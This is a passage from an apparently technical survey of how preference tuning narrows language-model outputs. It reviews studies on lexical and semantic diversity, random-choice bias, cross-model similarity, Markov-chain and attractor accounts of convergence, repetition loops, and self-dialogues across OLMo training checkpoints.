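Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned models wrote stories with a wider range of words and phrases than the base model did, but the stories resembled each other more. From the base model to the final Think model, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Instruct line changed by almost the same amounts.

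Some of the rise in lexical diversity may come from the disappearance of repetitive loops rather than from a wider range. The measure pools all sixteen responses, so it also drops when a single response repeats itself, as base models often do at low temperatures. The rise is also consistent with the lower branching factors that Yang and colleagues found. Even with 1.2 options per token, a 500-token story has more than 10³⁹ equally likely versions, which leaves ample room for rephrasing.

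A third measure showed little loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues ran pairs of stories through a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. On its scale, where 1 means the texts are neutral toward each other, the base model scored 1.16 and the final Think model 1.12. The tuned stories still differed in what happened in them, even though their embeddings lay close together. The loss of variety also came with a clear gain in quality, since a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

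A test of wording alone would miss this narrowing, as it would in the long farewells of self-dialogues.

### Errors and real narrowing

Base models make more mistakes than tuned models, and wrong answers differ from right ones. Some of the lost variety is therefore only a loss of errors. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by repeating their measurements with correct answers alone, on six tasks where a program can check the result. The share of the loss that remained, which they regard as real narrowing, was as follows:

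| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Math (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

In the HumanEval task, the average distance between all attempts fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in the final Instruct model. But only 18% of the base model's attempts worked, and the distance between those was already just 0.12, so nearly all the variety that tuning removed came from broken code.

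None of these percentages applies directly to an open conversation, which has no correct answer. The instructions in IFEval come closest, because they fix some features of a response, such as its format, and leave the content open. Most of the narrowing on IFEval was real. But a base model's incoherent or off-topic replies would add to its measured variety in a conversation, as broken programs do in code, so a comparison of self-dialogues would need to allow for them.

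Shypula and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, find that preference-tuned models produce more variety than other models when only high-quality outputs are counted. This could happen if, say, only two of a base model's sixteen answers are usable, so it offers at most two good ideas. A tuned model with fifteen usable answers may offer three, even if those answers are more alike on average. OLMo 3's correct answers mostly don't show this reversal. On grade-school math, the base model had 1.7 effective answers among its correct ones, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the tuned models. On IFEval, the base model had 3.2, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 for the tuned models.

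### Choices that should be random

Requests for a random choice avoid the problem of quality, because every option is equally good and the right amount of variety is known. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions, at two sizes, for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 answers from each. The tuned models strongly favored 7, and by a standard statistical measure they were typically at least ten times further from an even spread than the base model. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning appears to have strengthened an existing preference. Of the tuned versions, the one trained with SFT alone was closest to an even spread.

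West and Potts also had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In their version of hide-and-seek, a program that could read the model's probabilities always searched the model's most likely hiding place. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and a player who hides at random would score about 71. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the base model scored 51, the version with SFT alone scored 6, and the version that added DPO scored −30. The last two differ by preference training, so the drop between them is some of the clearest evidence that preference training narrows a model beyond what SFT does.

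The evidence from West and Potts is more limited for creative writing, with only five poems per model on each topic. Human judges compared short poems from the base model and two tuned models on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), which fits the idea that training on human preferences favors agreeable over unusual text.

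*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* extends these results to other models and training methods. In its tests, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. With 42 ruled out, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

They then gave several base models and their tuned versions a set of target distributions, such as a 70/30 choice between two options, and measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, so 0 is perfect. Tuning raised the error from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen. The public description of the Mistral model mentions SFT but no RLHF. In OLMo 2, for which each stage is available, SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the error, which grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44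 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Two further tests tie the effect to post-training rather than to extra training in general. A version of Qwen with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary training, mainly on code, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model. In the second test, the researchers scaled the weight change from tuning up or down before adding it to the base model. The error rose with the size of the change, and at 125% of the original change it was higher than in the released model.

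The models still had the information they needed. When the researchers asked them to describe the distribution in a single answer, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. A collapsed model may therefore be able to list many possible topics and still pick the same one whenever it has to choose.

### Similar answers within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on chatbot logs. Their main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

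The similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for random pairs of responses is too low a baseline for these numbers, because random pairs usually answer different requests, while any two answers to one request share a topic. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, selected pairs of responses from the original project that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' own tests, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but the convergence is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

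The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, to which the models seemed to give two answers, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label each metaphor and found only one dominant answer. The river appeared in 90% of the original project's responses that they examined, and weaving in about 3%. In 750 responses from 15 more recent models, the river still appeared in about 80%. They present this as a correction because the models also gave many rare metaphors. But one answer that appears in 80 or 90% of responses is at least as strong a case for mode collapse as two common answers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so most of the other topics would make a weaker case.

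Neither study compares tuned models with their base models, so neither can show that tuning caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from shared training data, from tuning or from models learning from each other's outputs. The similarity also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify.

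They also compared responses to different requests, which had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A model's answers to unrelated requests had almost nothing in common beyond what any two models share. If a tuned model repeated one theme in everything it wrote, one would expect a larger gap. However, the requests in this test mostly set the subject, which the opening of a self-dialogue often doesn't do.

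### Comparison with human variety

A group of people might also choose the river nearly as often as the models do, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but suspected that most of the submissions were AI-written and did not use them.

Skobelev and colleagues, whose survey comparison found mostly narrow models, also compared the same four tuned models with human programmers. Before further training, a model's programs for one problem were between 0.74 and 1.64 times as similar to each other as the human solutions were. Tuned models can therefore be too varied, which the researchers call over-dispersion, as well as too narrow. A ratio of 0.74 means that a model offers about 35% more effective choices than human programmers. Some of that extra variety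 may come from faulty code, because the human programs were all accepted solutions.

Over-dispersion is compatible with the losses in OLMo 3 because it is measured against people, while the losses are measured against the base model. A model can lose half its variety in tuning and still be more varied than people on the same task. The mode-collapse explanation of self-dialogue depends on the comparison with the base model, where the loss varies from slight to severe by task.

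### Single prompts and long conversations

Nearly all these experiments generate each response with only a prompt in the context, so they measure the variety of something like the first message of a self-dialogue. They also reveal little about content. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can detect a narrower range of outputs but not which perspectives have disappeared.

Tuned models can behave differently once they see their own earlier choices. West and Potts also asked their models for sequences of ten random numbers. The tuned models, which had favored 7 so strongly, now avoided repeating any number. True random sequences most often contain three repeats, as did the base model's, but every tuned model most often produced none. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned versions also spread their numbers more evenly than the base model. A strong preference in a single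 answer therefore need not become a loop when the model can see its earlier choices. In a self-dialogue, a similar habit might push the models on to new topics. However, the request for random numbers may have encouraged the habit, and an open conversation contains no such request.

The result was different in rock-paper-scissors, where the models had the earlier rounds in context. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models did not consistently show this pattern. The history can make a tuned model's next choice more or less varied, depending on the task.

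Entropy also falls within a single long response, in base models as well as tuned ones. Yang and colleagues saw the branching factor decline even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find the cause, they replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens from outside the model and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model's own text accumulated. Tuning affected the branching factor's level and how fast it fell. In a simple agent task, an unexpected message about the environment also raised the branching factor, though less in heavily tuned models. In a self-dialogue, each incoming message comes from another instance of the same model and is likely to contain fewer surprises than a message from a person.

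## What a narrow distribution does when its output is fed back to it

In a self-dialogue, each message becomes the input for the next, so a slight preference in a single reply applies again at each turn. The simplest model of this feedback is a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are themes, and each step is one message.

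### A Markov chain over themes

Suppose there are only two themes, A and B. After a message about A, the next message is about A with probability 0.6 and about B with probability 0.4. After a message about B, the two themes are equally likely. In the long run, the dialogue must move from A to B as often as it moves from B to A. If a is the share of messages about A, then 0.4a = 0.5(1 − a), so a is about 56%, whichever theme came first.

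To make the model narrower, raise every probability to the power 4 or 8 and rescale the results to add up to one. Typicality bias has this form, although the power estimated from ratings was only about 1.14 for a 200-token reply, which would leave A's share at 56%. Higher powers change the chain much more:

| Power | Probability of staying with A | Average run of messages on A | Entropy of the choice after A | Long-run share of A |
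|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.97 bits | 56% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 6.1 | 0.65 bits | 75% |
| 8 | 0.96 | 26.6 | 0.23 bits | 93% |

A comes to dominate because the model already leaned toward it. If both themes had a 0.6 probability of continuing, each would take up half of all messages at any power. At a power of 8, each theme would last about 27 messages at a time, so a 30-message conversation would mostly keep to one theme, but that theme would be A in half of conversations and B in the other half. Narrowing can therefore make single conversations monotonous without making different conversations alike, and the Claude finding concerns both the monotony within conversations and the similarity between them.

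The theme that dominates in the long run also needn't be common at the start. Suppose a model talks about ordinary subjects, switches to farewells with probability 0.01 per message, and switches back with probability 0.001. Farewells then make up 0.01/0.011, or 91%, of messages in the long run, although they almost never appear in a sample of first replies. Squaring the probabilities raises this share to 99%, but it also makes the switch to farewells about a hundred times rarer, so the chance of one within 30 messages falls from 26% to 0.3%. In a conversation of realistic length, a narrower model could therefore be less likely to reach the theme that would dominate in the long run.

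Research on the evolution of language has addressed a similar problem. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews work on iterated learning, in which people acquire a behavior by observing others who acquired it the same way. In the Bayesian version, learners combine the examples they have heard with a prior bias to assign a probability to each possible grammar. According to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a modeling study of language change, simple chains of learners who pick a grammar at random according to these probabilities always converge on the prior. Learners who always pick the most probable grammar may amplify a weak bias. The powers in the table cover the same range, since a power of 1 leaves the model's sampling unchanged and a very high power makes it always pick the most probable option. The analogy is loose, because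 a language model's weights don't change during a conversation.

### Settling, staying and exact repetition

"Convergence" can mean that a process settles into a stable long-run mix, that it stays on one theme, or that it repeats itself word for word. These outcomes have different causes.

A chain can settle into a stable mix of themes without low entropy. The two-theme chain does so at power 1, where it changes theme every two or three messages. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It treats the whole text in a model's context window as the state, so a window of K tokens from a vocabulary of T has roughly Tᴷ states. The chain has a single long-run distribution over these texts, regardless of the prompt.

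The theorem has little practical force for a conversation. After n tokens, the remaining influence of the prompt is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. For GPT-3, the table of transitions has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. With so many possible texts, ε is so close to zero that the limit stays near 1 for far longer than any conversation lasts.

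Lower entropy can even slow a model's approach to its long-run mix of outputs. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of zeros and ones and ran it at several temperatures. It reached its long-run mix after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and 300 at a temperature of 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2. The two-theme chain behaves similarly. With each message, the influence of the first theme shrinks to 10% of its previous size at the power 1, but only to 46% at the power 8. The starting point tends to affect a narrow model's output for longer, which makes it harder to explain why conversations with different openings should end alike.

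Staying on one theme requires low entropy in the choice of the next theme, given the current one. But low entropy isn't enough, because a model that always follows theme A with theme B and theme B with theme A is perfectly predictable, yet changes theme with every message.

A deterministic model with a bounded context must eventually repeat itself exactly. At a temperature of zero, the same context window always leads to the same continuation. Because the number of possible windows is finite, one of them must recur, and the text then repeats forever. This holds whatever the model's training, but the first repetition can take up to Tᴷ steps, where T is the vocabulary size and K is the window length in tokens. The argument therefore can't explain why real models fall into loops after a few dozen messages.

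### The influence of earlier messages

Each step of the two-theme chain depends only on the latest message, whereas a real model receives the whole conversation, up to the limit of its window. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Old Habits Die Hard*. For each combination of model and dataset, they built 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns from existing sets of questions. Depending on the dataset, they recorded whether each reply was false, a refusal, or sycophantic (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They then fitted a chain with two states, behavior present and behavior absent.

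Their main measure is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. It equals 1 if the previous state has no effect on the next one, and it is 1.1 in the example with themes A and B. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and six datasets, and was nearly 1.6 for refusals and about 1.1 for false answers.

Part of this persistence probably comes from the questions, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar ones next to each other. A model that refuses one harmful request is likely to refuse a similar one even if the first request has no effect on its second response. In a test with one Llama model, they kept the question fixed and varied only the preceding state, and the sums were between 1.03 and 1.20. Persistence also weakened when they shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing.

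Simhi and colleagues also compared replies that followed an unbroken run of one behavior with replies that followed a run interrupted two or three turns earlier. The behavior was more likely to continue after the unbroken run, though the latest turn mattered most. The probability of staying on a theme can therefore rise the longer the theme has lasted, which a fixed probability of 0.6 leaves out. In a self-dialogue, this rise would look just like the effect of a higher power, even though the model's weights had not changed. The study's conversations test only part of the feedback, because the questions came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's answers.

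### Repeated rewriting

Repeated rewriting is closer to the simple chain, because the model receives only the latest version of a text, so it can't copy from earlier ones. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked tuned models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The English tests used 1,000 human-written sentences.

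The texts soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings, so that each version resembled the one from two rounds before. Wang and colleagues scored this as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. For comparison, they give an edit distance of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase, or a score of 0.32.

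The models also became more certain as the rounds went on. Perplexity, which like the branching factor expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, fell and then levelled off. The variety of the candidate paraphrases, measured by the Vendi score, fell with it. This is a direct observation of entropy falling inside a loop while the weights stay fixed.

The cycle has two steps because a paraphrase must differ from its input, and the previous version is usually a good paraphrase of the current one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Other reversible tasks produced two-step cycles too, with scores ranging from 0.65 for making informal text formal to 0.87 for translating back and forth.

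The cycles were hard to break. They continued despite random switching among four prompts and among four models. Higher temperatures made successive versions differ more but didn't end the cycle, and still higher ones produced nonsense. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Since the cycle persisted across alternating models, it can't depend on quirks of one model's weights. The models seem to favor many of the same wordings.

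In each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which favors this result because it makes the process much more predictable than ordinary sampling. When they chose a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened. They tested no base models, so the experiment can't show whether tuning contributes. Because every version had to keep the meaning of the original, the experiment concerns the convergence of wording, not of themes.

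The same model's output can also converge under one instruction and keep changing under another. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.8, starting from a sentence about the power of music to connect people. One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning, and the other was to summarize the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

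| | Fluency prompt | Negation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous version | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | about 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable clusters of versions | 1 to 5, depending on the threshold | none |

The weights and temperature were the same in both runs, so they alone can't determine whether a loop settles. Tacheny's evidence comes from only one model and one starting sentence, and the fluency prompt practically tells the model to keep the text the same. The cluster test also requires consecutive versions to be similar, so it would miss a regular alternation between two opposite sentences. Finding no clusters therefore doesn't by itself rule out a cycle.

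### Chains of transmission

An open self-dialogue has no instruction to preserve or negate anything. Among these experiments, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest equivalent. It passed texts along chains of 50 model instances, each of which received only the previous instance's text and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The study tested six tuned models on 20 human-written texts, with five chains for each combination, and measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

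To find attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the final value of a property from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial

If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value of I/(1 − s), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if a model's line for length has I = 800 characters and s = 0.2, the attractor has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 1,000 characters. A text of 2,000 characters ends at 1,200 and one of 500 ends at 900, and further chains would bring both toward 1,000.

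Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. An open conversation is even less constrained, so attraction should be strong there too.

However, this kind of strength measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, not how similar the final texts are to each other. If every chain ended at a random value unrelated to its start, the slope would be zero and the strength would be 1, the maximum. A high strength is evidence that the process settles into a long-run distribution, which doesn't require a narrow model. The full distributions for toxicity do show a narrow peak near zero, but for positivity, the two Llama models ended with two separate peaks.

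For Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, and had no clear effect when the model continued the text. If attraction came from low entropy, a higher temperature should have weakened it.

Perez and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, and found that the base models had attractors too. Tuning strengthened the attractor for toxicity and weakened the one for difficulty. It also shifted the attractors' positions, so that texts ended up shorter and harder to read.

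The first reply also predicted the later ones poorly. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Measurements of variety in single replies may be equally unreliable for predicting long dialogues.

### Repetition in base models

Models without preference training also fall into loops. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles alone. When it always chose the most probable word, it got stuck repeating whole sentences, although only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text repeat the one before.

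To find the cause of repetition, Xu and colleagues put a sentence into the context up to 100 times and measured the probability of each of its words in the next repetition. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further repetitions raised the average probability until it leveled off. The effect appeared even for meaningless strings of random words, which no human preference could have favored. The researchers suggest that when the last few words match an earlier passage, the model uses a learned shortcut and copies the word that followed there.

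Copying from the context explains how exact loops can form quickly. A Markov chain with only one step of memory can't represent this copying, because it depends on text far back in the context. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that repetition occurs in models of various sizes and architectures, and that earlier work attributes it to a copying skill learned in training. A loop alone is therefore not evidence of preference training.

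Narrowing could still make loops more likely. Xu and colleagues found that when sentences were repeated, those with a higher initial probability rose more in probability and levelled off at a higher value. A narrow model gives its own typical sentences a high probability, so repetition should reinforce them more strongly. Random sampling reduces the risk because it produces less probable sentences and sometimes breaks the pattern.

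Direct comparisons, however, suggest that tuned models repeat themselves less. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked base and tuned models to list facts, often requesting more items than there were true answers. Once a model ran out of facts, it could repeat earlier items, invent new ones or stop. The tuned versions of Llama, OLMo and Pythia repeated fewer items on average than their base versions and in most cases invented more. Within a long answer, even the best models tended to move from inventing facts to rephrasing earlier ones, and finally to repeating them exactly.

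Ivgi and colleagues studied lists rather than conversations, mostly used deterministic decoding, and counted repeated facts rather than repeated themes. A tuned model could avoid repeating a sentence and still return to gratitude in every message, just as the tuned models in the story experiments varied their wording but produced similar content. Comparing self-dialogues from different stages of a model's training would be a more direct test.

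### Why the messages get shorter

In the Asterisk interview with Bowman and Fish, interviewer Clara Collier raised a problem for explanations based on feedback. If each instance picks up and exaggerates what the other wrote, she said, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it calms down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails at several points. The early talk of consciousness, for example, could have led only to deeper and deeper philosophy, but the conversations pass through distinct phases. Length poses the same problem as intensity. Two instances that exaggerate each other's long, ecstatic messages should write even longer ones, but the last turns of very long runs are almost empty.

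The problem is serious for the idea that a slight bias keeps growing, but less so for the idea that the process settles. In the two-theme chain, A's share rises only to a fixed level. Ko and Geiping found something similar when instances of the same model discussed controversial topics without assigned positions. After each turn, a questionnaire measured how strongly the instances supported the statement under discussion. Each model's answers stabilized at its own level instead of becoming more and more extreme.

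A chain can also pass through phases. Silence could be rare at first and become likely only after a long exchange of thanks. It could then be hard to leave, because an empty message gives the other instance little to respond to and the context fills with short messages to copy. Very long runs would then end in silence. But this describes the pattern without explaining it, because someone has chosen transition probabilities that lead to silence, and reduced entropy doesn't determine those probabilities.

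A narrower distribution could directly favor short messages. The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long message is extremely improbable. Suppose a model replies with a single candle emoji once in a thousand times, and otherwise writes 200 tokens with a branching factor of 1.2. The long replies are spread over about 7 × 10¹⁵ equally likely versions, so the candle is by far the most probable single message. If training squared the probability of every complete message, the candle would go from 0.1% of replies to nearly 100%.

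This calculation depends heavily on what the training sharpens. Squaring each token's probability separately, as a temperature of 0.5 does, has the opposite effect. If the long replies all begin with the same token, the candle's share drops to about one in a million. The result also changes if raters respond to the average probability per token, which Zhang and colleagues used to estimate typicality bias. By that measure, the long replies are much more typical than the candle. Raters would also normally find an empty reply less useful. The calculation therefore shows only that narrowing can shorten messages under certain conditions. It doesn't explain why Claude's messages become short so late.

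Length tendencies learned in training may matter more. Ivgi and colleagues found that tuned models were more likely than base models to produce the token that ends a reply, which makes very short turns more likely. In the chains run by Perez and colleagues, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B. Feedback therefore does not generally shorten texts, and whether they become shorter or longer must depend on the model and the task.

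Falling entropy within a conversation can explain why messages become predictable and why the exchange stops developing. It is partly circular as an explanation of message length, because entropy per message falls whenever messages get shorter, whatever the reason. A 200-token message with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 53 bits of entropy, while a single emoji chosen from 20 has at most 4.3 bits. Entropy per token avoids this problem, but it doesn't predict whether messages will get longer or shorter. Two instances that repeat the same 300-word hymn forever are as predictable as two that exchange empty messages.

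## Whether self-dialogue converges more after preference training

If narrow outputs make self-dialogues converge, each stage of training that narrows a model's outputs should also make its self-dialogues more repetitive or more alike. The most direct test so far is in the MATS post that described GPT-5.2's loop about gym grades. The test used 32-billion-parameter OLMo models saved at successive points in training. Each checkpoint's self-dialogues started from the same five prompts, such as "This is an open-ended space. Go wherever feels right", and ran for 30 turns. A standing instruction told both instances to be helpful assistants. The test covered both the Instruct line and the Think line, with the Think models' written-out reasoning removed from the messages.

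### Self-dialogues at successive checkpoints

The models were most repetitive after SFT. Early in this stage, at step 1,000, the two instances sent each other identical lists of safety-policy points, followed by a growing chain of postscripts offering help. By step 6,000, they were repeating whole paragraphs word for word in all five conversations. In the Instruct line, the SFT model fell into exact loops of stock assistant phrases between the second and eleventh turns.

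DPO made the dialogues more varied. After DPO, the Instruct model wrote a web-programming tutorial, a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing, and ideas for a festival about artificial general intelligence. The paper reports no clear attractor at this stage.

The richest conversations came early in reinforcement learning and covered physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had turned into short meditative exchanges in which the instances told each other, with leaf emoji, that they were present and waiting. In the final released model, only two of the five ended this way. One of the others was still making progress on the Fermi paradox, the question of why humans have found no sign of alien civilizations.

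With five runs per checkpoint, the drop from four to two is weak evidence of a real change. A difference at least that large would arise about half the time even if the two checkpoints behaved identically. The contrast between SFT and DPO is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many DPO conversations looped, which the post doesn't report. If all five SFT conversations looped and no DPO conversation did, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. If two of the five DPO conversations also looped, the figure would be about 17%.

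### A check by compression

The authors judged the conversations by reading them. A commenter on the post ran a rough numerical check by compressing the published transcripts with Brotli, a general-purpose compression program, and dividing each file's original size by its compressed size. Brotli saves space mainly by replacing repeated passages with short pointers to the earlier copy. Suppose a message of 1,000 characters compresses to 400 on its own. Thirty identical copies would take up little more than 400 characters, for a ratio of around 70. Thirty unrelated messages that compress equally well on their own would have a ratio of 2.5, and thirty farewells that express the same sentiment in new words would have about the same ratio. The ratio therefore measures repeated wording and barely reflects repeated themes.

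| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think, 32B | 17.0 to 53.7 (13 files, median 30.4) | 15.9 | 14.6 to 17.3 (4 files) |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 20.4 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7B | 21.7 to 56.9 (6 files) | no file | no file |

The ratios support the authors' main point. Of the 18 files from the 32-billion-parameter Think line, the five from after SFT are among the six least repetitive. OLMo 2, an older family that the post barely discusses, shows the same fall from SFT to DPO.

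The check is less useful on finer points. The post calls step 6,000 the low point of SFT, but the two highest ratios in the 32-billion-parameter line come from step 1,000. The ratios for four files from that checkpoint range from 17.0 to 53.7, so runs of the same model can differ threefold. The list has no file for step 2,300, where the meditative exchanges were most common. It also has none for the OLMo 3.1 Instruct line, so the clearest example of DPO's effect is based only on reading the transcripts.

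The absolute values probably depend on how the files store the text. Dialogues between two different commercial models have ratios of 3 to 4, while Claude Opus 4.5 talking to itself has a ratio of 11.7, although the authors found that it got stuck less than other models. Repetition within conversations can't easily explain such a wide gap. Each file may also pool several conversations, and phrases they share would raise the ratio even if no single conversation repeats itself.

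### The mismatch with single responses

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues tested, DPO made single responses less varied, mostly in the Instruct line, and reinforcement learning slightly reversed this loss in the Think line. The dialogues, by contrast, became more varied after DPO and more uniform late in reinforcement learning. In the Think line, which the meditative exchanges appear to come from, both changes are the opposite of those in single responses.

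OLMo 2 shows a similar contrast. DPO narrowed its stories and worsened its random choices, but the 32-billion-parameter version repeated less wording in its self-dialogues after DPO than before.

A token-level study of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 makes it less likely that these mismatches come from comparing models of different sizes. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave each checkpoint answers written by itself and by other models, and measured the entropy of its next-token predictions. The base model's entropy was about the same whoever had written the text. After SFT, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, the effect also appeared in the user's turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

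In a self-dialogue, each instance receives the other's messages as user turns. This evidence suggests that such messages become especially predictable to the model at the DPO stage, so self-dialogues should become more repetitive after DPO. However, the study measured the model's uncertainty while reading, not the variety of its replies.

A better explanation for the mismatch is that preference training can make first replies more uniform and later replies more varied. The exponential formula for the optimum applies separately in each context. After a fresh prompt, it concentrates probability on the replies that raters like best. When the conversation already contains three copies of the same paragraph, the most probable reply may be a fourth copy, which few raters would prefer. Suppose the SFT model sends the copy with probability 0.95, which means an average run of 20 identical messages.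 If a new reply earns 0.5 more reward than the copy and β is 0.1, the odds of copying fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The probability of copying drops to 0.11, and the entropy of the choice between copying and not copying rises from 0.29 to 0.51 bits.

The technical report *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centered models, reports that supervised fine-tuning left the model prone to repetition loops. The developers added a preference-training stage to correct this before reinforcement learning.

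*DeLoop* (2026) measured how often AI agents get stuck repeating an action. It collected loops from the model's own attempts at programming tasks and used them to build preference pairs for DPO. In one series of tests with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the loop rate was 6.5% after DPO, rose to 29.7% after further SFT on successful solutions, and fell to 2.3% after a final round of DPO. SFT can therefore bring loops back even when the examples solve the task.

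The details of preference training also matter. When *DeLoop* added a term that anchored the model's likelihoods, the loop rate on one mixed dataset rose from 19.0% to 42.1%. Both projects chose preference data to suppress loops, whereas OLMo's developers were training a general assistant. The OLMo data may still have had some of the same effect. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the DPO data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model included preference pairs from multi-turn conversations, which the Think data lacked. Such pairs could teach a model not to repeat itself. But if the larger models used similar data, these pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the compression ratios fell in the Think line too.

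The difference in model size still limits the comparison. The extra certainty that Asvin G. and Lindsey found on a model's own text was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at 70 billion, so results from a 7-billion-parameter model may not predict how a 32-billion-parameter one behaves with its own messages. Karouzos and colleagues also used thousands of prompts that set a task, whereas the five openings in the MATS experiment all invite the model to talk about anything.

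Even with these reservations, the OLMo results count against the simplest version of the convergence claim, in which every loss of variety in single responses makes self-dialogue converge more. They are compatible with a weaker version, since SFT caused the largest losses of variety in both lines and the SFT models looped the most. A supporter of the mode-collapse explanation could also argue that exact loops hide convergence on themes, which becomes visible only once DPO has removed the loops. The late meditative exchanges would fit that argument. But the released OLMo models, whose responses to single prompts vary about as little as any model's, still had no consistent end state of their own.

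### Return to base-model behavior

One of the post's authors proposed a different explanation in the discussion below it. Developers train an assistant on conversations with people, but two assistants left alone soon produce text unlike anything in that training. The author suggested that this unfamiliar context weakens the behavior learned in post-training, so the models revert to the habits of the base model, including repetition. As evidence, the author noted that early SFT checkpoints of OLMo repeated themselves much as a base model does, and that their loops became more coherent as training continued. The author offered this as a working theory and thought something more interesting might explain the resemblance.

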